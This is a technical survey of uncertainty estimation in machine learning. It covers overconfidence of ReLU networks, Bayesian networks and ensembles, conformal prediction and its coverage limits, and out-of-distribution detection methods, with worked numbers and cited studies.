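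Like average error, epistemic calibration is a property of a whole distribution of inputs, so it guarantees nothing about a particular image or after the input distribution shifts. It is also hard to measure because test cases must be grouped by the predictions of every model in the ensemble. If each model's predictions are divided into intervals, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of models, so Hoarau instead used clustering to form 100 groups for the image experiments.

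In those experiments, calibration depended on how well the model suited the data. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a flat boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on two Gaussian clouds that such a boundary separates well. On CIFAR-10, where each of ten tasks was to distinguish one class from the other nine, it had one of the worst average calibration errors among the methods designed to measure spread, because its error was 0.24 for trucks, though close to zero for the other nine classes.

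## What do Bayesian networks and ensembles report away from the data?

Unlike Gaussian processes, neural networks have no exact formula for their error bars, so researchers approximate their uncertainty in several ways. These approximations can differ completely far from the training data, mostly because of how each method computes its estimate.

### How the methods work

The last layer of a classifier computes a score z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities by dividing each e^(z_k) by the sum of these terms over all classes. The largest probability is the network's confidence. It requires no extra computation, but it comes from a single set of weights, so it can't show whether another set that fits the data equally well would give a different answer.

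A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five or ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their average probabilities are the prediction, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step. The user leaves it on after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and measures how much the outputs vary.

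A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data is seen. The prior usually treats the weights as independent normal variables with mean zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each set of weights by the probability those weights assign to the training outcomes, then rescales the result to give the posterior. The network's prediction is the average of the predictions from all possible sets of weights, weighted by the posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic network. The most faithful approximation is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights and samples each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Even for small image classifiers, this takes hours on eight GPUs.

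Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights searches for the single most probable set of weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The Laplace approximation centers a normal distribution on that solution, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior there. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly worsens the fit, and as wide as the prior in directions that the data don't constrain at all. The method needs no retraining, and users often apply it only to the last layer.

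Evidential networks output a distribution over class probabilities directly. In a common version, the network assigns each of K classes an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0. With S = K + Σe_k, the probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. If there are ten classes and no evidence, every class gets 10% and the uncertainty is 1. Ninety units of evidence for one class raise its probability to 91% and lower the uncertainty to 0.1. But the evidence is itself a network output, and the training data don't determine how it should change away from the data.

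The usual measure of total uncertainty across several sets of predictions is the entropy of their averaged probabilities, −Σp_k ln p_k. The average entropy of the individual predictions is taken as the aleatoric part, and the remainder, called mutual information, as the epistemic part. If one network gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 90%, the total is 0.69, the aleatoric part is 0.33 and the epistemic part is 0.37. If both give 50% and 50%, the total is still 0.69 but the epistemic part is zero.

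### Confidence along a ray

In a two-class ReLU network, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Eventually αx stays in one of the network's unbounded regions, where the difference is an affine function of α:

g(αx) = sα + b

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|sα + b|))

Unless s is zero, the confidence tends to 1 as the distance grows. With s = 2 and b = 0, it is 88% at the original input, 98% at twice the distance, and within about two billionths of 100% at ten times the distance. The network has learned nothing about these distant inputs, but its logit continues along a straight line, and softmax converts the large logit into near certainty.

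Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for any number of classes and almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in an unbounded region. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by a constant, doesn't prevent this high confidence. If the logits are divided by 3, an input has to be about three times as far away to reach the same confidence.

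They also measured how much images of random noise had to be scaled up before the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiple was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Pixel values have upper limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But when they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still had a confidence above 95%.

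Training can reduce overconfidence on the kinds of input it includes. Hein and colleagues penalised confidence on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, stayed at 76%.

### What a Bayesian last layer changes

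Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a normal distribution on the last layer's weights and left the rest of the network alone. Let φ be the features entering that layer, μ the mean of its weights and Σ their covariance. For two classes, averaging over the weights approximately replaces the logit μᵀφ with

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

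As the input moves out along a ray, the features eventually grow in proportion to α. The numerator and denominator then both grow in proportion to α, so z levels off. The next table continues the example with s = 2 and b = 0, assuming that the features grow in proportion to α from the start. The standard deviations are for the logit at the original input.

| Multiple of the original input | Single network | Bayesian last layer, standard deviation 1 | Bayesian last layer, standard deviation 4 |
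| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 68.6% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 95.9% | 68.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 96.1% | 69.0% |

The Bayesian layer limits confidence, but the limit can still be high. In this example, confidence rises with distance, and lowering the limit also requires low confidence at the original input. Kristiadi and colleagues prove the corresponding trade-off for the prior variance, where increasing the variance lowers confidence everywhere. A real network does better if distant inputs activate features that the training data rarely used, because the last-layer weights on those features are more uncertain.

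The experiments mostly support the method for extreme inputs. On noise images scaled up 2,000 times, the method lowered the average confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. The MNIST network stayed at 99.9% with a Bayesian last layer, although a Laplace approximation covering all layers lowered its confidence to 55.6%. The researchers chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain it made the network on noise images, which favours the method in a test on noise.

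The gain was much smaller for ordinary unfamiliar images. The benchmark score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. When the CIFAR-10 network was used to distinguish images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 test images, the AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

### Why uncertainty levels off

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles and dropout. They let one input variable grow without limit and held the others fixed. If every network's logits keep changing with that variable, then confidence, the variance of the class probabilities, entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values. Far enough from the data, doubling the distance barely changes any of these measures.

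This happens because each network usually becomes certain of one class, which turns the ensemble into a vote. With five networks, disagreement measured by mutual information is 0 when all choose the same class, 0.67 when they split three to two, and 1.61 when each chooses a different class. Five votes can split in only seven ways, so only seven values are possible, and the networks' arbitrary slopes determine which one occurs.

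The theorem doesn't show that the fixed value is low, so disagreement among ensemble members can still be a useful warning even if it doesn't grow with distance. In a two-dimensional example, Ulmer and Cinà found large regions of constant uncertainty for an ordinary ensemble and for dropout, but less so for an ensemble trained to encourage its members to differ. Their result also doesn't cover categorical inputs or GELU networks.

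Dropout can also remain confident when the units' outputs grow. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.02 to a logit of 2, and dropout switches each one off half the time and doubles it otherwise. The logit then has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the units' outputs grow tenfold, the logit becomes 20 and its standard deviation 2. The spread is still a tenth of the logit, so nearly every pass gives the same confident answer.

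The 1.61 is also the maximum for any ensemble of five networks. Mutual information measures how much we would learn about the label from being told which network is right, so with M networks it can't exceed ln M nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that this cap makes disagreement a poor measure of how far an input has shifted. Adding networks raises the cap only until it reaches the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes.

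An ensemble usually fails before it reaches the cap because its members agree too much. Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% house-number images. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many difficult CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement rose with the aleatoric part of the entropy for both kinds of image and didn't clearly distinguish the house numbers.

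### Directions in which the training data never vary

The methods closest to exact Bayesian inference fail in a more surprising way. This failure gets worse as the number of unused directions in the input space grows, so it is especially relevant to high-dimensional data.

In MNIST, the corner pixels of every training image are zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them have no effect on any training prediction. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the distribution of these weights at the prior. If a test image has noise in the corners, each posterior sample multiplies the nonzero pixels by random weights, and the resulting random values pass through the rest of the network.

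MAP training, by contrast, penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so the trained network ignores the corners whatever they contain. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why carefully sampled Bayesian networks can be less accurate on shifted data than one ordinary network.

The pixels don't have to be black, or even constant. Suppose that all the training inputs satisfy some linear equation,

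c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

and that the first-layer weights and biases have independent normal priors with the same variance. Izmailov and colleagues proved that for each unit in the first layer, the combination of weights and bias corresponding to this equation keeps its prior distribution exactly. The MAP solution sets the same combination to zero. More training data from the same source don't help, because they satisfy the equation too.

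The number of such independent equations is the input dimension minus d*, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. The thousand sensors described earlier, whose readings depend on four underlying quantities, satisfy 996 of them. Suppose each sensor develops independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1. The part of the noise that violates the equations then adds a random term to the input of every first-layer unit, with a standard deviation of about

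0.1 × 0.5 × √996 ≈ 1.6

With eight sensors and the same four underlying quantities, the figure would be only 0.1.

In a linear model, averaging over many posterior samples removes this randomness, because the extra weights have mean zero, and the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. In a ReLU network, averaging leaves a shift because each unit cuts off negative values. If a unit's input would otherwise be zero, adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 raises its average output from zero to about 0.63. This shift can affect units throughout the layer.

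Izmailov and colleagues checked the mechanism by adding noise to MNIST images. The Bayesian and MAP networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. Noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied least barely affected the MAP network but hurt the Bayesian network's performance. The sampled weights in these low-variance directions had almost exactly their prior distribution.

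The loss of accuracy can be large. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, a 20-layer Bayesian network was 44% accurate and the MAP network 69%, although the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points better on unaltered test images. With one choice of prior, Bayesian networks trained on MNIST did no better than guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Rotating or shifting the digits did much less harm, probably because these changes mostly preserve the linear equations.

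Convolutional networks use the same weights across an image, so a black corner causes no problem by itself. But the same theorem applies to the small patches they process, and neighbouring pixels in a patch are often closely related.

Deep ensembles avoid this problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution. Their robustness depends on the penalty, since without it the unused weights stay at their random starting values. But if the penalty makes every member insensitive to a direction, moving an input along it changes none of their predictions, so their disagreement can't rise. That is fine when the change is irrelevant noise, but it also means the ensemble won't detect a new kind of object in the corner of the picture.

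In the Bayesian network, an unused weight could instead be anything the prior allows. This is a defensible way to represent ignorance, but it makes predictions worse when the change in the inputs doesn't matter. The training data can't determine which approach is right. Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy with a prior that gives weights a small variance in directions where the inputs vary little, in effect assuming that those directions are unimportant. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles on most shifts, but still worse than a single MAP network on images with altered contrast.

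A Laplace approximation of the last layer also leaves unconstrained weights at their prior variance, so its uncertainty can rise when an input activates unused features. But in the two-class formula above, z has the same sign as the original logit, so the added uncertainty never changes the predicted class.

### Tests on shifted data

According to Aldomà and colleagues, a well-known comparison by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that no method's uncertainty was a good indicator of distribution shift. An ensemble of only five networks did best. Haußmann and colleagues also caution that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under shift depends on the method.

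In *Machine-learned uncertainty quantification is not magic*, Lagerquist and colleagues tested five uncertainty methods on networks that emulate atmospheric radiation calculations. They trained the networks on real atmospheric profiles and tested them on profiles with fictitious cloud and ozone layers. None of the five methods widened its intervals enough to account for the large errors on the fictitious profiles.

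The networks did much better when the training data included a little variation along each direction in which the test data differed. They then extrapolated to larger changes along those directions with some success, though the researchers still found the results "somewhat concerning". This fits the explanation by Izmailov and colleagues, since even slight variation in the data provides some information about the corresponding weights. The improvement required knowing in advance which directions would matter.

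More recent benchmarks compare the methods on ordinary image collections. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from images in three other collections. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

| Unfamiliar images | Dropout | Ensemble | Laplace |
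| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.860 | 0.845 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.865 |

An AUROC of 0.87 means that about one pair in eight is ranked in the wrong order. This is consistent with the experiment by Aldomà and colleagues, because disagreement can be higher on average for house numbers even when their scores overlap heavily with those of difficult familiar images.

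The choice of measure mattered more than the method. Hofman and colleagues also tried a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class, ignoring differences in confidence. This lowered the ensemble's score on house numbers from 0.872 to 0.776. They warn that the ranking of measures may depend on the kind of shift.

A larger benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) used a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the first task, the classifier could decline to label the images it was least certain about and was scored on its accuracy on the rest. A single network was highly competitive. In the second, the classifier had to detect images very unlike those in ImageNet, and ensembles were clearly better than a single network. Evidential methods were among the worst at both tasks.

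The benchmark also tested whether epistemic uncertainty identifies the cases where more data would help most. Starting with 1,000 labelled examples, each method repeatedly chose 1,000 more to label. On two tabular datasets, no method beat a single network that chose the examples with the smallest gap between the probabilities of its two most likely classes. Most did no better than a single network trained on randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better, mainly because averaging several networks made the predictions themselves more accurate.

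### When ensemble disagreement is useful

The case for ensembles is that users often need only a ranking of which predictions to distrust, which doesn't require error bars of the right size. Zeni and colleagues, for example, found that disagreement among five models of atomic forces tracked errors about as well as the density of the training data did. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential regression could all identify localised disturbances in the data when used to predict the probabilities of particle collisions. Evidential methods therefore seem useful in some settings, despite their poor results on ImageNet.

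Recalibration can help when uncertainties are ranked well but their sizes are wrong. *uncertainty calibration in molecular machine learning* (2026) tests ensembles and evidential regression on two collections of molecules. The original uncertainties were systematically miscalibrated, but simple corrections fixed this without retraining the models. When the uncertainties were used to choose which molecules to add to the training set, calibrating them reduced the number selected by more than 20%.

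A correction fitted near the data doesn't necessarily work further away. For example, five ReLU networks fitted to x² between −1 and 4, as in the earlier example, might continue from x = 4 with slopes of 7.6, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4. At x = 10 their predictions would have a standard deviation of 1.7, but the error of their average would be 36, or 21 times the spread. At x = 20 the error would be 57 times the spread, because the spread grows in proportion to the distance beyond the data but the error grows with the square of that distance. The larger spread at x = 20 correctly indicates that the prediction there is less reliable than at x = 10, but no single correction factor gives the right error bar at both points.

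Even the ranking fails if the networks all make the same mistake. If all five continued with a slope of 8, they would agree at every distance. Networks with similar architectures trained on the same data often continue a trend in similar ways, so their agreement is weak evidence that the trend continues.

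## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does the guarantee lapse?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, sets the width of an interval from a model's errors on held-out data instead of from disagreement between models. It guarantees the interval's average coverage however bad the model is. The guarantee holds in any number of dimensions, which makes it the strongest reply to the claim that uncertainty quantification in high dimensions is always extrapolation.

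### The algorithm and its proof

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose we want 90% intervals and have 999 labelled cases, called calibration cases, that were not used in training.

1. Train a model f̂ on the rest of the data.
2. Compute the absolute error |y − f̂(x)| for each of the 999 calibration cases.
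3. Sort the errors, and let q be the 900th smallest.
4. For a new input x, return the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, q is the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Their 1,000 errors are then exchangeable too, because the model was fixed beforehand. Without ties, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the true outcome if the new error is at most q, which happens exactly when it is among the 900 smallest, with probability 900/1,000, or 90%. For other values of n, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so with about a thousand calibration cases the coverage is between 90% and 90.1%.

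This argument doesn't involve the dimension or the convex hull because it reduces each case to a single number, its error. In one dimension, new values rarely fall outside the range of the sample. The new error has only a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the range of the 999 calibration errors. So even when the prediction is an extrapolation in the geometric sense, the comparison that determines the error bar is almost always an interpolation.

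The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model either. A poor model has large errors on the calibration cases and therefore wide intervals, but the same coverage. But the calibration cases have to be separate from the training cases. A model in the interpolation regime fits its training cases exactly, so calibrating on them would give intervals of zero width.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. If the errors are continuous, coverage varies from one calibration set of 999 to another, around 90% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

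Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the same guarantee from a statistical test. For each possible outcome y, they add the case (x, y) to the data and test whether the enlarged dataset looks exchangeable. The prediction set consists of every y that passes. They also prove that, for any data distribution, some conformal method gives the smallest sets on average among all methods whose coverage is valid for exchangeable data. But this optimal method replaces the absolute error in step 2 with a score based on the true distribution of y given x, which is unknown in practice. Short intervals therefore still depend on a good model, even though distribution-free coverage is easy to get.

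### Coverage at a single input

The four steps above give every input an interval of the same width, so the width can't show which predictions are less reliable. Other scores allow the width to vary, but the guarantee still holds only on average over inputs.

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which coverage is exactly right on average but very uneven. Let x and y be independent standard normal variables. The smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the cases is a disc of radius 2.15. If we use its vertical slices as prediction intervals for y, coverage is 97% at x = 0 and 56% at x = 2. Beyond x = 2.15 the slice is empty and coverage is zero. Since x gives no information about y, the sensible interval is ±1.64 at every x. The disc covers too much where data are plentiful and too little where they are sparse, which is where extrapolation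 is a concern.

Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved that when the inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that works by adding a rare case to the data.

Suppose a method achieves such coverage with a sample of 1,000 cases, and let x₀ be any input and y₀ any outcome, however absurd. Suppose also that a new distribution produces the case (x₀, y₀) with probability one in a billion and otherwise draws from the original distribution. A continuous distribution produces exactly x₀ with probability zero, so under the new distribution the outcome at x₀ is always y₀. The method's interval at x₀ must therefore contain y₀ with probability at least 90%.

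But a sample of 1,000 includes the planted case with a probability of at most one in a million. The data are almost always the same as they would have been without it, so the method must include y₀ at x₀ with a probability of almost 90% under the original distribution too. The planted case can be made arbitrarily rare, so this probability must be at least 90%. Since y₀ could be any number, each number must be in the interval at x₀ with probability at least 90%, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

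This applies to every continuous input distribution, so it doesn't help if the true function is smooth and simple. A method that ignored the data and returned all real numbers 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise would do just as well.

An assumption about the function removes the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues point to ordinary linear regression. If y really is a linear function of x plus normal noise of constant variance, the textbook interval has exactly the stated coverage at every x, even off the support. Its width is proportional to

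√(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x)

where X is the matrix of training inputs. With 1,000 standard Gaussian training inputs in 100 dimensions, this factor is about 1.05 at a typical new input and 3.5 at one ten times further out. The interval widens at the right rate because the assumption of linearity determines that rate. If the true function is curved, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Coverage within groups

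Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with coverage of 1 − α in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals that miss at most αδ of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one group of share δ, that group's miss rate is at most α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, we would use 99.5% intervals for everyone.

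They proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. With normally distributed errors, the intervals widen moderately for groups that make up 10% of the population, from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard deviations. For groups as small as one in 1,000, they widen to ±4.06, and calibration requires at least 19,999 cases.

Most people would be satisfied with coverage in groups of similar inputs, so Barber and colleagues also considered groups that form a ball or a half-space. If the dimension d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of labelled cases, a flat cut can separate almost any selection of the cases from the rest. Half-spaces are then as flexible as arbitrary groups, and the same limit applies to any method whose guarantee covers all exchangeable data. For full-size ImageNet images, no such method can beat this limit with a dataset of up to about 75,000 images. Under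 further assumptions about the errors, near-optimal intervals become possible when d is far smaller than δn/(ln n)².

A more practical option is to divide the input space into bins in advance and calibrate separately in each. Lei and Wasserman call the resulting guarantee local validity. It works because new cases fall in the same bins repeatedly, whereas a continuous distribution never produces exactly the same input twice. A bin needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite 90% interval. Cutting each of 20 variables in half creates about a million bins, which would require more than nine million calibration cases even if the data were spread evenly across them. In an empty bin, the only interval that keeps the guarantee is the whole real line.

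### Reweighting for a known shift

If the new cases come from a different distribution, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the proof fails. In one kind of change, called covariate shift, the distribution of x changes but the dependence of y on x does not. A guarantee of coverage at every input would hold under any covariate shift, but no such guarantee is available. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) therefore aims for valid coverage under one known shift.

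Their method gives each calibration case a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in the new distribution) / (density of x in the training distribution)

so inputs that have become twice as common count twice as much. The new input also gets a weight, which the method assigns to an error of infinity, because the new error is unknown. After dividing all the weights by their total, q is the smallest value such that calibration errors up to q carry at least 90% of the weight. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

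When the new input carries more than 10% of the weight, the calibration errors carry less than 90%, and the interval is unbounded. With 999 calibration cases whose weights average 1, this happens once the new input's density ratio exceeds 111. The theorem requires the ratio to be finite, so the new distribution can't put probability where the training distribution has none. At an input outside the training support, the ratio is infinite, all the weight falls on the unknown error, and the formula returns the whole real line.

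Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five input variables. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial shift in two of the inputs. With the true weights, coverage under the shift rose to 90.8%.

In practice the weights are unknown, but we can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the density ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). Coverage was 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. But in about 2% of cases the forest's estimate of p was exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. Capping p at 0.99 kept the intervals finite, but it could also hide the fact that an input is outside the support.

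The method deteriorates quickly as the number of shifted variables rises above five. The table uses the earlier example, in which the mean of every Gaussian input variable shifts by 0.3 standard deviations. It assumes 999 calibration cases and exactly known weights.

| Variables (d) | Effective sample size | New inputs with an unbounded 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 406 | almost none |
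| 25 | 105 | about 1% |
| 50 | 11 | about 13% |
| 100 | 0.1 | about half |

The two distributions have the same support, so none of this is extrapolation in the sense of predicting outside the support. The guarantee still holds for d = 100, but largely because an unbounded interval always contains the true value.

Estimating the weights adds a further problem because, as Tibshirani and colleagues note, the ratio of two high-dimensional densities is difficult to estimate. They suggest a way around this when a shift has a simple cause. In their example, a change in a population's mix of ancestries shifts the distribution of its genetic measurements. If ancestry affects the outcome only through the genes, the density ratio for ancestry alone gives the correct weights, however many genetic measurements there are.

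### Methods built for extrapolation

Haußmann and colleagues point out that conformal prediction doesn't control how intervals behave outside the support of the calibration data. Several recent methods try to extend conformal prediction beyond that support, and each replaces exchangeability with an assumption about how errors continue there.

One of them extrapolates to higher confidence levels rather than to new inputs. With 999 calibration errors, a 99.95% interval would require the 1,000th smallest error, which doesn't exist. According to Engelke and colleagues, Pasche and colleagues (2025) address this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest errors. Coverage then approaches the target as the sample grows, provided the tail of the error distribution has the assumed form.

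*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits formulas that predict a language model's loss from quantities such as computing power and training data size. Refitting a formula to resampled data would give a spread of predictions, but this spread shrinks as data accumulate, even if the formula stops holding. The paper instead sorts the training runs along the axis of extrapolation and calibrates on prediction errors along it. This assumes that past extrapolation errors are exchangeable with the next one.

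Whether that is reasonable depends on the function. If we extend x² along its tangent from any point, the error one unit further on is always 1, so past errors predict the next one exactly. For x³, the error one unit beyond a point a is 3a + 1, so errors from earlier starting points are smaller than the next one.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) shows what can happen when the calibration data stop short of the test range. Bahmani trained networks with built-in physical laws to predict upper and lower limits for the stress in stretched soft biological tissue. A conformal step then widened the limits by a constant learned from calibration data. Because measurements from a single stretching test are strongly correlated, Bahmani treated whole tests rather than individual measurements as exchangeable, and scored each test by its largest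 error.

The predictions at first followed the true response well on simulated artery walls stretched further than any in the training or calibration data, but at very large strains the intervals became narrower than the spread of the data. The conformal step couldn't prevent this. Its correction was negligible for one of the two stress components, so that component's interval width at large strains came almost entirely from the networks' own extrapolation. Tests that run to larger strains also aren't exchangeable with those that stop earlier. Bahmani adds that the method mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty and doesn't model epistemic uncertainty, which may matter more outside the range of the data.

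Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, make the prediction intervals widen as inputs get farther from the centre of the training data. Their measure of distance accounts for the spread and correlation of the variables. They fit polynomial upper and lower limits to the model's error as a function of this distance, using calibration cases that include many near the edge of the data. Beyond the edge, they use the upper limit to widen the interval.

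In a test on y = x³ plus noise, with 40 training points between −4 and 4, the resulting band contained the observations from −8 to 8. On eight standard regression datasets, with the most distant cases held out, coverage was 100% both near the training data and far from it. A Bayesian neural network also reached 100% coverage on the distant cases in five of the eight datasets.

The trade-off is wider prediction intervals. Chen and Ferson report width as a multiple of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome. For concrete strength, the average width was 2.5 near the data and 13 far from it. For a ship propulsion dataset, it was 235 near the data and 242 far from it. A fixed band between those two percentiles has a width of 1 and contains 90% of all outcomes, so the wider intervals provide almost no information.

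Chen and Ferson do not prove coverage beyond the data. Coverage there would require the polynomial to keep bounding the error. In the earlier example of a network that continued x² in a straight line, the small errors near the edge of the data did not show how fast the error would grow beyond it.

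## Can a system detect that an input lies beyond its training data?

A conformal interval keeps its coverage only while new cases resemble the calibration cases, so users need a warning when an input doesn't. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to provide that warning by comparing a score for each input with a threshold. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), it should accept familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones, and it should be calibrated without unfamiliar examples. For instance, a developer can choose the threshold that accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs. The share of unfamiliar inputs that are also accepted depends on what those inputs are.

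### Leverage and the hull test

One of the oldest scores comes from linear regression. The leverage of an input x is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X is the matrix of training inputs. This is the term that widens the textbook regression interval away from the data. Its average over the n training inputs is p/n, where p is the number of coefficients, and a common rule flags any input above 3p/n. With 1,000 standard Gaussian training inputs in 100 dimensions, the threshold is 0.3. A typical new input has a leverage of about 0.11, and one ten times further out has about 11.

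Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction, so it can't detect a gap in the middle. If the training inputs lie on a circle, the empty centre has the lowest leverage.

The hull test is also simple to state, but computing the hull is impractical in more than a few dimensions. The hull can have of the order of n^(d/2) faces, which is 10^15 for 1,000 points in ten dimensions. King and Zeng avoid computing it by using linear programming, as described earlier, to search for weights that make x an average of the training inputs. For the same 1,000 points, there are 1,000 unknown weights and 11 equations, one for each coordinate and one that makes the weights sum to 1. Any solution proves that x is inside the hull, so there is nothing to minimise. Their program takes seconds even with many variables.

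King and Zeng applied the convex hull test to a common question in political science, the effect of democracy. Their data covered 5,814 country-years, described by variables such as trade openness and infant mortality. For each country-year, they switched the form of government from full democracy to autocracy, or the reverse, and kept the other variables the same. Only 28.4% of the resulting cases were inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the data included similar autocracies, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was not. Autocracies recast as full democracies were inside only 17.6% of the time. On average, only 2.4% of the data was close to these cases (within a tenth of the data's range), so estimates for them depend heavily on the choice of model. King and Zeng later accepted that the test may be too conservative for an analyst whose assumptions about the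 model are correct.

The convex hull test separates plausible questions from implausible ones when there are six or seven variables, but with hundreds of effective dimensions it flags almost every new input as outside the training data. Once there are more dimensions than training points, the hull has no volume, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* calls computing it "ultimately useless".

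### Applicability domains

Chemists who predict toxicity from molecular structure use the term "applicability domain" for the region where they consider a model reliable. Under the OECD's principles for using such models in regulation, developers should define one. They often do so using leverage, limits on each variable, or distances to the nearest training molecules.

Environmental scientists do something similar. They might train a model on soil samples from a few hundred sites, then predict a value for every pixel of a continental map. To find the "area of applicability", they measure how far each pixel is from its nearest training site in variables such as rainfall and elevation, weighting each variable by its importance to the model. They divide this distance by the average distance between training sites. They set a threshold by doing the same calculation for sites held out in cross-validation,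 and leave pixels above it blank on the map. This threshold is sensible because the cross-validation error applies only to inputs about as isolated as the held-out sites were.

These methods depend on error growing with distance from the training data, as it often does in small tabular datasets. In *Analysis of machine learning prediction reliability based on sampling distance evaluation*, Askanazi and Grinberg (2024) tested a distance measure that uses every training point. They sorted the test points in each of 15 datasets into ten groups by this distance. Average error rose with distance in every dataset except one on forest fires, where they suspect the recorded variables were too uninformative to predict the outcome at any distance.

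In four datasets, removing correlations between the variables turned a weak or absent relationship between distance and error into a strong one. In the four datasets examined point by point, all the outliers were in the most distant fifth of the data, although that fifth was only two to three times as far away as the closest fifth.

### Scores from a trained network

For images, researchers usually compute distances between a network's learned features instead of pixels. The Mahalanobis score is

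min over classes c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

where φ is the input's feature vector, μ_c the average feature vector of class c, and Σ the covariance of the features. The covariance makes distance count for more in directions where the data vary little. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and a class is centred at zero. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in the ordinary sense, but their scores are 4.2 and 80. A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no particular shape for the classes and uses the distance to, say, the 20th nearest training example.

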